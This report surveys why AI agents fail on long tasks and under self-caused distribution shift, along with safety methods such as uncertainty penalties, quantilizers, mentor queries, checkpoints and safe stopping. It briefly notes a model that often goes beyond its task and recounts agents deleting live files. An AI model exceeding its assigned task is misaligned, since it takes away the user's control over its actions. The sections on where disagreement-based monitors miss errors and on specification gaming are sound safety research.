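Success also dropped sharply as the number of things to track grew. On the object-moving task, the agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five rooms, containers and items, and never with 20 or more. A finer scan placed the drop at about 14. For other models, it came at about 19 (GPT-4o mini), 16 (GPT-4o) and 10 (Llama 3 70B). Song and Cai write that stronger models reach the limit later, but GPT-4o mini reached it later than the larger GPT-4o.

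All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks and the format of the written record are artificial, so the particular limits are weak evidence about current agents. The order in which the record and the actions fail may hold more generally, but Song and Cai did not test it on realistic work such as software repair.

### Is failure gradual or sudden?

If every step fails independently with probability ε, an agent completes n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n, which declines smoothly as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, treats this as a useful baseline, not an established law. One of its counterexamples is Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs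 with a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's context window was, so running out of memory does not fully explain them.

If each run collapses suddenly but at a different time, the average performance of many runs still declines smoothly. Song and Cai report a steady fall in accuracy before the first invalid action, but this is an average, so individual records may have failed more abruptly.

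The sharp drop in success that Song and Cai report is across task sizes, not over time within a run, and it could occur without a threshold in the error rate. For example, an agent might have a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step when it tracks five things, and that chance might grow eightfold whenever the number of things doubles. Over 40 steps, the agent would succeed 96% of the time with five things, 73% with ten, 7% with 20 and almost never with 40. Song and Cai chose the object-moving task for their main tests partly because success had dropped by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring settings in a pilot, so a steep drop on that task is weaker evidence about agents in general.

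Song and Cai's (2027) follow-up in *World Model Science* qualifies the comparison with a phase transition, such as water boiling. They found that errors came in longer bursts than independent errors would. When they deliberately stressed an agent in a puzzle, the amount of stress predicted collapse almost perfectly (AUROC 0.979). In a simulated retail service, naturally occurring stress predicted later errors with an AUROC of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted them about as well. In simulated household tasks, agents soon abandoned mistaken beliefs, but they often abandoned correct ones too. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence does not support a "universal or sharply defined critical regime".

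The task length at which agents start to fail also depends on the kind of task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that reliably moves a single block but fails completely when a task needs three steps in a row. Web agents can handle tasks of similar length. Chen and colleagues found no general theory that predicts when a run will fail, so an agent can fail suddenly, with limited warning, after a long record of success.

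### Unfamiliar conditions or forgotten facts

Many of these errors involve ordinary facts, such as which folder the agent should have built the website in. Zhao and colleagues attributed 57.9% of decisive errors to ignoring, forgetting or misreading available information, or to acting on assumptions the agent could have checked. They attributed only 24.0% to a lack of knowledge. In Song and Cai's tasks, the difficulty was keeping track of familiar kinds of objects and conditions. Wang, Bai and colleagues likewise found that planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks grew longer.

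These results suggest that today's agents fail more often because they lose track of their situation than because they encounter something new. Such errors are still faults of the world model, like those of the Manhattan taxi model that had a good map but lost track of its position.

An agent that forgets a fact can also end up in unfamiliar conditions. Once it is wrong about which folder it is in, its later commands create a combination of files and assumptions that would rarely occur in an expert's run. Lauffer and colleagues' student agents drifted away from their teacher during a run, and self-conditioning may add further errors. The studies of failed runs did not measure how unusual each situation was relative to the model's training, so they can't show how often forgetting led to unfamiliar conditions.

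The remedy depends on which problem the agent has. An agent that has lost track of which folder it is in can find out with a single command. Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate the team runs. It classified 41 of the 95 as cases where checking beliefs against the environment could have caught the error, and only 35 as cases where restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough. Restoring would have fallen short mainly because the same faulty plan or instructions would have led the agent wrong again. In a truly unfamiliar situation, an agent could check every fact correctly and still mispredict what its next action would do.

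## Whether greater capability removes the failure

More capable systems make fewer mistakes, so they should put themselves in unfamiliar conditions less often, and a better world model should help them cope when they do. Much of this has held true for recent models. But people also give better systems longer and more important jobs, and the consequences of a large change are hardest to predict when nobody has made such a change before.

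### How long a system can go without an error

Suppose a system gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before. It then completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a success rate s and solving for t gives

t = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no error | Steps with a 99% chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
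| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets the system complete tasks about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to argue that tests of single steps understate progress. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one percentage point on such a test, but it cuts the error rate tenfold. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, had found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time was doubling every seven months. Sinha and colleagues show that such growth is possible even while gains in accuracy per step keep shrinking.

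The right-hand column matters more if one error can do permanent damage. Even at 99.9% accuracy per step, a system can take only ten steps before its chance of having made no errors drops below 99%.

The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task, which is often wrong. The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' recordings still solved nearly three-quarters of the tasks in which they made a mistake. The formula also assumes that accuracy stays constant, which is usually too optimistic.

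### Why accuracy falls as a task goes on

To measure the decline, Sinha and colleagues chose a simple task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even for the best of the main group, which had 32 billion parameters, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy were constant, that would mean getting about 95.5% of turns right.

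A model might do worse either because its context (the text it reads before answering) is getting longer or because that text contains its own earlier errors. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

A longer history alone worsened performance somewhat, but larger models suffered less from it, and three models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the planted history was correct. Size did not help with planted errors, and even these large models did worse as the history contained more of them. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes, and larger models are better at continuing text.

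Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show this self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning, so the training probably mattered. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task rather than plausible continuation. The reasoning models also don't receive their old reasoning on later turns, and they did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models too.

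This gain from capability is real but limited. A wrong total changes only the transcript, so a model is right to ignore it. An agent that has moved files to the wrong place has changed the disk, so it can't ignore its mistake. The score also counts a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so high accuracy at turn 100 doesn't show that the model repaired any earlier errors.

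In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tracked the effect of a single wrong value in a longer task. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and no reasoning processed 400 records, one at a time. For each record, it wrote a running count, did a small sum, and flagged the record if it had seen it before. In 20 runs, the count was never wrong. Serval then altered the model's own answer around step 100 to make the count 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting up from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

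The model kept adding one correctly, but it was adding to a wrong count. The later commands of Google's coding agent also started from a false state, after it failed to create a folder. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe the same problem in agents' working materials, where a table built without a needed filter stays in use and later steps rely on it as if it were correct. One reminder did not reliably fix the count. In a further test, Serval disrupted the model with irrelevant text before every step and corrected it once, after its first error. In five of the 15 runs the model never recovered, and in four it recovered for a while and then went wrong again.

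Larger models were better at recognising repeated records. After step 173, the chance per step of a first such error was 1.3% with 8 billion parameters, 0.16% with 14 billion and 0.05% with 32 billion, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. But the count failed in two of the largest model's 20 runs and in none for the two middle sizes. In Song and Cai's results, the point of collapse also varied between models, but it did not always come later for the larger one. Serval's experiment tested one family of models, with reasoning switched off, on one artificial task, so it can't show how a current agent would behave.

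One proposed remedy is to keep the context short. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) hypothesizes that a model becomes less reliable as its context fills with its own earlier output, even if that output is irrelevant, and has the model work from summaries. A summary would help by cutting irrelevant text, but it would pass on any wrong count it contained.

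### What more reasoning doesn't supply

Reasoning helps a model carry out a known procedure. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one reply at least 80% of the time, which implies about 99.99% accuracy per step. The best models without reasoning could add no more than six.

Greater capability has helped less with judging which course of action will work out. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on forks in long projects, where the better choice depends on later work. The models chose less accurately when the consequences lay further ahead. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and raised GPT-5.6 Luna's by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest at the forks where they did worst, which suggests that they recognised the difficulty. The paper's explanation is that the deciding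 evidence appears only in the later work. If so, a model can't find that evidence by reasoning longer about what it already has.

How a model uses its reasoning also matters. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that models reasoning one step at a time made short-sighted choices early on and seldom recovered, even in environments with fixed rules and no randomness. Models that compared whole sequences of actions recovered much more often. But looking ahead works only as well as the world model used to predict outcomes, and the search can select a plan that looks good only because those predictions are wrong.

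The newest models still lose accuracy over longer chains of events. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated three-dimensional scenes in which one event has to set off the next. On chains of 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (run in Claude Code) scored about a fifth of what they scored on short chains. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, so part of the weakness came from the model's setup.

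### What a robust agent must know

Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind connect capability with world models more directly. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that makes a decision in an environment of connected variables, such as treatments, diseases and symptoms. Something then changes one or more of the variables, and the agent knows what changed but cannot retrain. They prove that an agent able to choose optimally after every change in a large class must have learned a causal model of the environment, that is, which variables affect which and how strongly. An agent that falls slightly short of optimal must have learned an approximate model, with errors that grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall.

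The proof recovers the model by finding the points at which the agent switches from one choice to another. One of the paper's examples is a doctor who moves to a new ward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose treatment is worthwhile if a patient's chance of having a disease is above 20%. An experimenter mixes patients from the ward with people known to be healthy and tells the doctor the proportions, but not who is who. If the doctor stops treating when ward patients make up less than half of the mixture, the doctor must think that 40% of the ward has the disease, because half of 40% is 20%. If the doctor always chooses optimally, 40% is also the true rate. Repeating the test after the ward has received a new drug shows what the doctor knows about the drug's effect.

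The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models*, concerns an agent that pursues many different goals in one environment. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state and P̂ the probability in the model recovered from the agent's behaviour. If the agent handles goals of up to n successive parts, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then

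|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the model can be wrong by at most 7.5 percentage points about an event with a probability of 50%. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit is 1.5 points, so an agent could meet the theorem's standard while treating the event as impossible. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned about rare outcomes, even serious ones such as the loss of a company's database.

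Neither theorem quite covers an agent that changes its own conditions. Richens and Everitt exclude tasks in which the agent's decision affects the environment. They did this mainly to simplify the proofs and expect the result to extend further, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper whose title reports such an extension. The second theorem does let actions change the environment's state, but it assumes that the rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other, so nothing is irreversible. If a move to a new database counts as a change of state, the theorem covers it only if the agent could move everything back.

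The two theorems together also imply that coping with a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. If two things always change together, an agent can use that pattern for any goal without knowing which causes the other, as long as no one interferes with either. So an agent that has handled every task in an office may still not know what will happen after it reorganises the office.

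Another gap is that Richens and Everitt's agent knows what has changed, which an agent that has altered its surroundings by accident usually does not. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* offers a method for this case. The agent keeps probabilities for what has changed as well as for the current state, but it still needs a causal model that can represent the possible changes.

*General agents contain world models* concludes that if nobody can model an environment well enough in advance, an agent will have to learn some of it while acting, and that it can learn only as fast as the environment responds.

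### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this kind of learning. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls but no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and the goal. The designers avoided making the games similar to existing ones, and most of the games are private, so developers can't train on them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two finished it.

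In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation scores each level by dividing a strong human player's number of actions by the system's and squaring the result. A system that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
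| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The GPT-6.2 Astra scores come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and the Claude Fable 5.2 score comes from his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

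In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup also preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's 37-point gap therefore measures how much worse it does without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved all six levels of one game with its reasoning preserved. Losing earlier reasoning is a handicap in a game whose rules the player has to work out, though it may have helped Sinha and colleagues' models.

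ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game, so it was building an explicit world model as it played. AI can now learn an unfamiliar environment from a few interactions. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model built a world model, but writes that nobody knows how robust this ability is.

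Some of the improvement could reflect practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for the puzzles although nobody had given it the code. The foundation deliberately made the private games in the third test different from the public ones, which makes direct preparation harder. Practice on similar games could also be useful in itself if it teaches a model how to explore.

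### New conditions without an undo button

ARC-AGI-3 is easier than the real world in several ways. The rules of each game stay the same while the player learns them, and nothing moves until the player acts. The first level is a deliberately easy introduction. The controls can include an undo button, and a bad move lowers the score without harming anything outside the game. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

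Suppose a player faces five identical buttons. One opens a door, one destroys the room and three do nothing. A player who can restart will always find the door in at most five presses. Without a restart, the player succeeds only by happening to press the door button before the destructive one, a 50% chance. The player's ability to learn is the same in both cases, and greater ability would not improve the 50% chance without some evidence about which button is which.

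Such evidence often exists in practice. A command to delete files has a name, a manual and a long history of accidents, and a capable agent will have read about them. Several of the coding agents' failures also resembled a level of ARC-AGI-3, since the agent could have avoided them just by checking the disk or working out what its next command would do. A system that can infer the rules of an unfamiliar game in a few moves should make far fewer of these mistakes.

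Skill at such games is much less likely to carry over to conditions the system has just created, because those conditions have no manual and the first experiment may do the damage. A company that hands its purchasing, pricing and hiring to agents within a month has no earlier case to consult. Its suppliers and customers will react over the following year, long after the agents have acted.

Researchers could measure part of this difference by removing the undo button from the games, allowing only one attempt, and making the rules change in response to the player's earlier moves. If the same models scored nearly as well, that would be strong evidence that general skill is enough to handle self-caused shift too.

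Marcus expects many problems with open-ended tasks and the best results where answers are easy to check. Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra partly fits that expectation. He finds the model extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted, and says it often goes beyond the task. That is more a failure to understand people than to predict events, but it shows that a model can score perfectly on unfamiliar games and still be unreliable at other work.

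### Fewer errors on larger jobs

There is a strong case that greater capability reduces the problem when errors show up quickly. Larger models handle long histories better, reasoning has removed self-conditioning in at least one family of models, and the best systems now learn new rules in fewer trials than most people. An agent that makes fewer errors also departs less often from familiar conditions. If its accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its chance of making any error in the same 69-step job falls from 50% to about 7%.

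But people rarely keep the job the same. If they respond to the improvement by giving the agent a 693-step job, the chance of an error is back at 50%. If an error in the longer job also does ten times as much damage, the expected damage per job is ten times what it was. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that greater capability can reduce errors per step while the harm from errors grows. Whether the harm grows depends partly on decisions by the people who deploy the system, and competition pushes them toward larger jobs.

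The results of larger changes are also harder to predict. A model has seen thousands of programs similar to one with a small repair, but far fewer systems similar to a redesigned payments network. A stronger system can reason further from general principles and test many parts of a plan in advance. Even so, *The Tasteful Agent* found that current models, which were already strong, were least accurate about the choices whose consequences lay furthest ahead. For greater capability to remove the failure, models' foresight would have to improve at least as fast as their power to act, and progress on tests with quick feedback is weak evidence that it will.

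If other people's systems improve at the same time, a system's surroundings also become harder to predict. For example, the two competing traffic forecasters' predictions would still swing even if both became more accurate on last month's data. A more capable forecaster might detect that the other was reacting to the same drivers and correct for it, but it would then need a model of the other forecaster, which is also learning.

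Greater capability will probably remove most errors of the kind now common in incident reports, such as missing folders and misread commands. It is less likely to remove errors about slow, rare or irreversible consequences, because even a system that learns well gets few chances to learn from them. These errors would make up a growing share of the remaining failures, and they can also do the most harm.

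## Whether caution can replace an accurate world model

A system that can't predict what its next action will do may still avoid harm if it acts cautiously. Engineers can make it rate uncertain plans lower, stay close to what people ordinarily do, ask for help, or take only reversible actions. None of these methods requires a fully accurate world model, but each relies on other knowledge, such as where the model is weak or whether stopping is safe, and the system's own actions can make that knowledge outdated too.

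### Marking down uncertain plans

An *uncertainty penalty* lowers the score of an action according to how unsure the world model is about its result. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use one to train policies from recorded data. If r is the predicted reward and u the uncertainty, the system maximizes

r − λu,

where a larger λ makes it more cautious. Another method, MOReL, ends an imagined run as soon as the uncertainty passes a threshold. The penalty is softer, so a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground.

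In the earlier example of a planner comparing 10,000 plans, the planner almost always chose a novel plan that the model overrated. If u equals the typical size of the model's error, setting λ to 2 cuts the chance of that to about 7%, and setting it to 3 cuts it to about 0.2%. But with λ at 3, the planner would also reject a novel plan really worth 2 in favor of a familiar one worth 0 about six times in seven.

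Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's real reward is at least as high as its penalized score, so a policy that scores well after the penalty will also perform well in the real environment. The proof requires u to be at least as large as the model's real error for every state and action. Nobody can check this without knowing the environment's true rules, so in practice engineers estimate u.

Researchers usually estimate a model's uncertainty by training several models on the same data from different random starting points and measuring how much their predictions differ. The predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are thin. For example, five models trained mostly on asphalt driving might predict that a car will stop in 19 to 21 metres on asphalt, but give answers between 22 and 90 metres for gravel. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based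 Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses penalties based on this disagreement to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

### When all the models share a blind spot

Disagreement among models can't reveal an error that they all make. Suppose each model's prediction is off by b + e, where b is the same for every model and e varies independently around zero with variance σ². The average squared error is b² + σ², but the spread among the models reflects only σ². Adding models improves the estimate of σ² but gives no information about b. If the models in the planning example agreed about novel plans as closely as about familiar ones, the penalty would lower the scores of both by the same amount, and the planner would go back to choosing novel plans.

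Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found such a blind spot. They trained three models to predict what happens when a robot pushes a T-shaped block, then changed the conditions partway through 200 runs. The table shows how much each quantity changed, with 1 meaning no change.

| Change | Real prediction error | Disagreement | Mismatch with the next image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
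| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Unexpected shove | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, errors nearly tripled while disagreement fell. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, below its 5% false-alarm rate. A change in lighting, which has no effect on how the block moves, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

The models received the pusher's speed as a number but had to work out the block's motion from images. They had learned to ignore how the block responded to earlier pushes, the only evidence that the floor is slippery. Khan and Šiljak therefore don't expect a more varied ensemble to help. The mismatch between the predicted and actual next image did rise, but a robot gets that warning only after it has pushed.

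Disagreement worked better in familiar conditions, where its correlation with the error one step ahead was 0.56, but over the long imagined runs that planners rely on, it ranked errors barely better than chance. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also recommends treating disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, not a complete anomaly detector. In classifier simulations, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that, for the same amount of human review, disagreement alone caught fewer errors than entropy, a standard measure of the average prediction's uncertainty. Hansen and Wang's warning signals did better, but only on recorded behaviour.

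### Choosing at random from the better ordinary actions

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at MIRI, limits harm without estimating where the model is wrong. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by predicted result, and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in ordinary behaviour. The quantilizer discards everything outside the best fraction and scales up the rest by 1/q, so it picks a with probability at most D(a)/q. If action a does harm c(a), then

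expected harm ≤ Σ_a [D(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times the ordinary amount of harm, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. This limit holds however bad the predictions are, and nobody has to list the harmful actions. Suppose people take some disastrous action once in 100,000 decisions, and a faulty world model rates it the best of all. A system that maximizes the predicted result would take it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would take it once in 10,000 decisions.

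The cap on harm is a multiple of the ordinary level, so it gives little protection if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous. It also loosens when the task requires something unusual. If one in a million ordinary proposals would cure a disease, q has to be about one in a million for the system to pick a cure reliably, which raises the cap to about a million times the ordinary level of harm.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three games where the stated reward differed from the real goal. The quantilizers imitated only the human runs with the highest stated reward. In one game, a simulated robot had to hop forward, but the stated reward measured how far it leaned forward, so the agent that maximized this reward fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three games. However, they did somewhat worse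 than imitation of all the human runs in two games, and clearly better only in the hopping game, when they imitated the top 1% of runs (q = 0.01).

Carey also proves that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on the direction of the error in the stated reward. The quantilizer has the best guarantee available when the reward can overrate an action but can underrate it only by a limited amount. If the reward can underrate actions without limit, imitation has a better guarantee. Model exploitation involves overrated plans, so quantilizers suit that problem fairly well. Carey notes that other researchers independently had the same idea in 2017 for planning with a learned world model.

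### How the cap multiplies over many steps

The cap of 1/q applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes at every step, each step can multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by up to 1/q, so the cap over T steps is (1/q)^T.

| Steps | Cap with q = 0.5 | Cap with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 100 billion billion |

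Suppose people would by chance take some ruinous sequence of 20 actions once in ten million attempts. A system that always picks from the better half of ordinary actions could take it about once in ten attempts. This worst case requires every action in the sequence to rank in the better half, which can easily happen if the world model overrates the state the sequence leads to.

The system could instead rank complete 20-step plans and pick from the better half, which would bring the cap back to 2. But it would then have to predict 20 steps ahead, and it would gain much less from its choices, since a plan only has to be slightly better than average to qualify.

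If the harm done by each step doesn't depend on the other steps, the total stays within the 1/q bound even when the system quantilizes step by step. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* generalizes this case to tasks with a finite number of states and gives an efficient algorithm. Self-caused shift breaks the assumption that the harm from each step is independent. For example, deleting a test copy of a project is harmless unless an earlier step filled the copy with links to live files. After several unusual choices, the system may also be in a situation that no person has been in, so there is no ordinary behaviour to sample from.

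### Treating a stated goal as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017, addresses gaps in the goal. The system assumes that its designer wrote a reward that works well in the conditions the designer had in mind. It then infers which true goals could have led the designer to write that reward:

P(true goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true goal, design conditions) × P(true goal).

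Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, describes a coffee-making robot that suits this method. The robot was trained only on an uncluttered surface, and now a vase is in the way. Suppose the stated reward deducts 1 point per second and doesn't mention vases. The true penalty for breaking the vase could be 0 or 50 points, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. The stated reward doesn't change those odds, because the design conditions included no vases and the designer would have written the same reward in either case. A robot that took the reward literally would knock the vase over to save three seconds, while one that planned for the worst plausible goal would go around, losing 3 points to avoid a possible loss of 50.

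However, the method works only if the robot recognises the vase as something new. If its vision system classifies the vase as a mug, the robot never makes the inference. The method also corrects only the robot's objective. A robot that wrongly predicts its arm will clear the vase will still break it, even if its objective penalises breaking vases.

### Planning for the worst and asking a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, apply worst-case planning to the world model. Their idealized agent assigns a probability to every world model in a large set and updates these probabilities as it learns. It considers just enough of the most probable models for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, such as 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst result across those models is best. It lets a mentor choose instead if the mentor might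 do much better, or if every option could turn out worthless.

Cohen and Hutter prove that if β is high enough, the agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For any such event, there is a world model that matches the true one until the event occurs, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models. With a high enough β, the agent always keeps the pessimistic model under consideration, so its worst-case prediction is always that causing the event will lead to zero reward from then on.

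The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the gloomy model's initial probability divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be 0.9999999 to bring this upper bound down to 1%.

A pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, and nobody has to describe the possible disasters in advance. But the theorem that shows this assumes the true world is in the agent's set of models, and no computer could carry out the calculations for a realistic set. The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave it to its mentor to cause anything unprecedented, whether a cure or a disaster.

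Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, look for a guarantee that doesn't need probabilities for whole world models. They first show that asking a mentor for help only occasionally is not enough in general. Suppose situations fall into 100 regions, the right choice in one region reveals nothing about the others, and a wrong choice has a 0.25% chance of causing catastrophe on average. An agent that acts 10,000 times but asks only ten questions has to guess in at least 90 regions. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in 10,000, even if the mentor would certainly avoid it.

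A guarantee is possible under two main conditions. The mentor's policy has to be simple enough to learn, and an action the mentor considers right in one situation has to be almost as safe in similar ones, a condition called *local generalization*. The algorithm follows a policy learned from the mentor's answers. It asks some questions at random, and it also asks whenever the current situation is too different from those in which the mentor recommended the same action. As the number of steps T grows, both the algorithm's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks a question go to zero.

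How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of features needed to describe a situation. Over T steps, the limit on the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the limit on extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with one feature and a million steps may ask on up to 10% of steps, and the risk limit falls by a factor of 100. With ten features, it may ask on up to about 72% of steps, and the risk limit only halves. A real agent could do better than these limits, but the theorem guarantees little for complicated situations within a realistic time.

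Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world where some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. Because the agent's actions affect which situations it meets later, the theorem covers self-caused shift as long as the world's rules don't change. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so it is reassuring only if the mentor would do well. The mentor's advice also has to be good in situations that the agent created and the mentor might never have entered.

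Agents have trouble recognising when to ask for help. Plaut describes tests in CoinRun, where an agent runs to the right-hand end of the level even after researchers have moved the coin. Ensembles and another standard method of detecting novelty did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so an agent that was taking too long would eventually get help. This worked only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game.

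### Making mistakes reversible

If people can detect and undo a mistake, the system doesn't have to predict it. For example, an agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 0.1% chance of finishing a 693-step job without an error. Suppose the job is instead divided into ten equal parts, and the agent goes back to a saved copy, or *checkpoint*, whenever a test of a part's result fails. Each attempt at a part succeeds about half the time, so the agent finishes after about 1,390 steps on average. It does twice the work but doesn't need to be much more accurate, provided that the tests catch every error and the checkpoint restores everything.

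A trial run can catch a mistake even earlier. Before the Claude Code script deleted the developer's live files, a preview could have listed what the script was about to delete, and the list would have been more than seven times as long as expected. A person or another program would still have had to notice the difference. A preview also can't show how customers will respond to a new price.

Checkpoints have similar limits. They can restore a database but can't reverse a payment or unsend an email, and they fail if the agent can damage them, as happened to the Git data in the same incident. For actions that no checkpoint covers, engineers can require approval or add a delay, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days before erasing them.

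Such limits work only if the system or its operators know which acts are irreversible. Deleting a folder named "~" looked like a routine cleanup, and Google's coding agent destroyed files by moving them, which is usually easy to reverse. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), Xie, Tajwar and colleagues present an algorithm for robots that learns to detect and avoid states it can't get out of, such as one in which the arm has pushed an object off the table. If it enters one anyway, it asks for help. In simulated control tasks, it needed less practice and fewer interventions than earlier methods. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a way to infer irreversibility from the order of events. If glasses are seen to go from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, breaking one is probably permanent. Both approaches learn from past examples, so they could still miss a new kind of permanent damage.

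### Is it safe to stop?

A simple rule is to shut a system down whenever it leaves familiar conditions. A commenter in the discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* gives the example of a factory robot that accidentally opens an emergency exit. The robot comes to a controlled stop because a program that has learned to compress images of the factory can't compress the daylight and buildings outside. Another participant replies that a new machine in the factory might look ordinary enough to compress well and still behave in ways the robot has never encountered. *OOD-RL-Bench* confirms that such programs can sometimes reproduce unfamiliar inputs accurately.

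Even a system that always recognised unfamiliar conditions would still have to decide what to do next. Stopping is also an action, and its effects depend on what the system has already done. A delivery robot can safely stop in its warehouse but not halfway across a railway line. An agent that stops while moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to make it safe.

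Suppose the next step has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 1,000, an expected loss of 10. The system should stop if stopping would cause a loss of 2, but should usually continue if that loss would be 50. To choose correctly, the system or its designers need to know how large the loss from stopping would be in conditions that the system's own actions may have created. A safe fallback therefore needs a reasonably accurate world model of its own, though a much smaller one, because the effects of one well-tested way of stopping are easier to predict than those of every possible plan.

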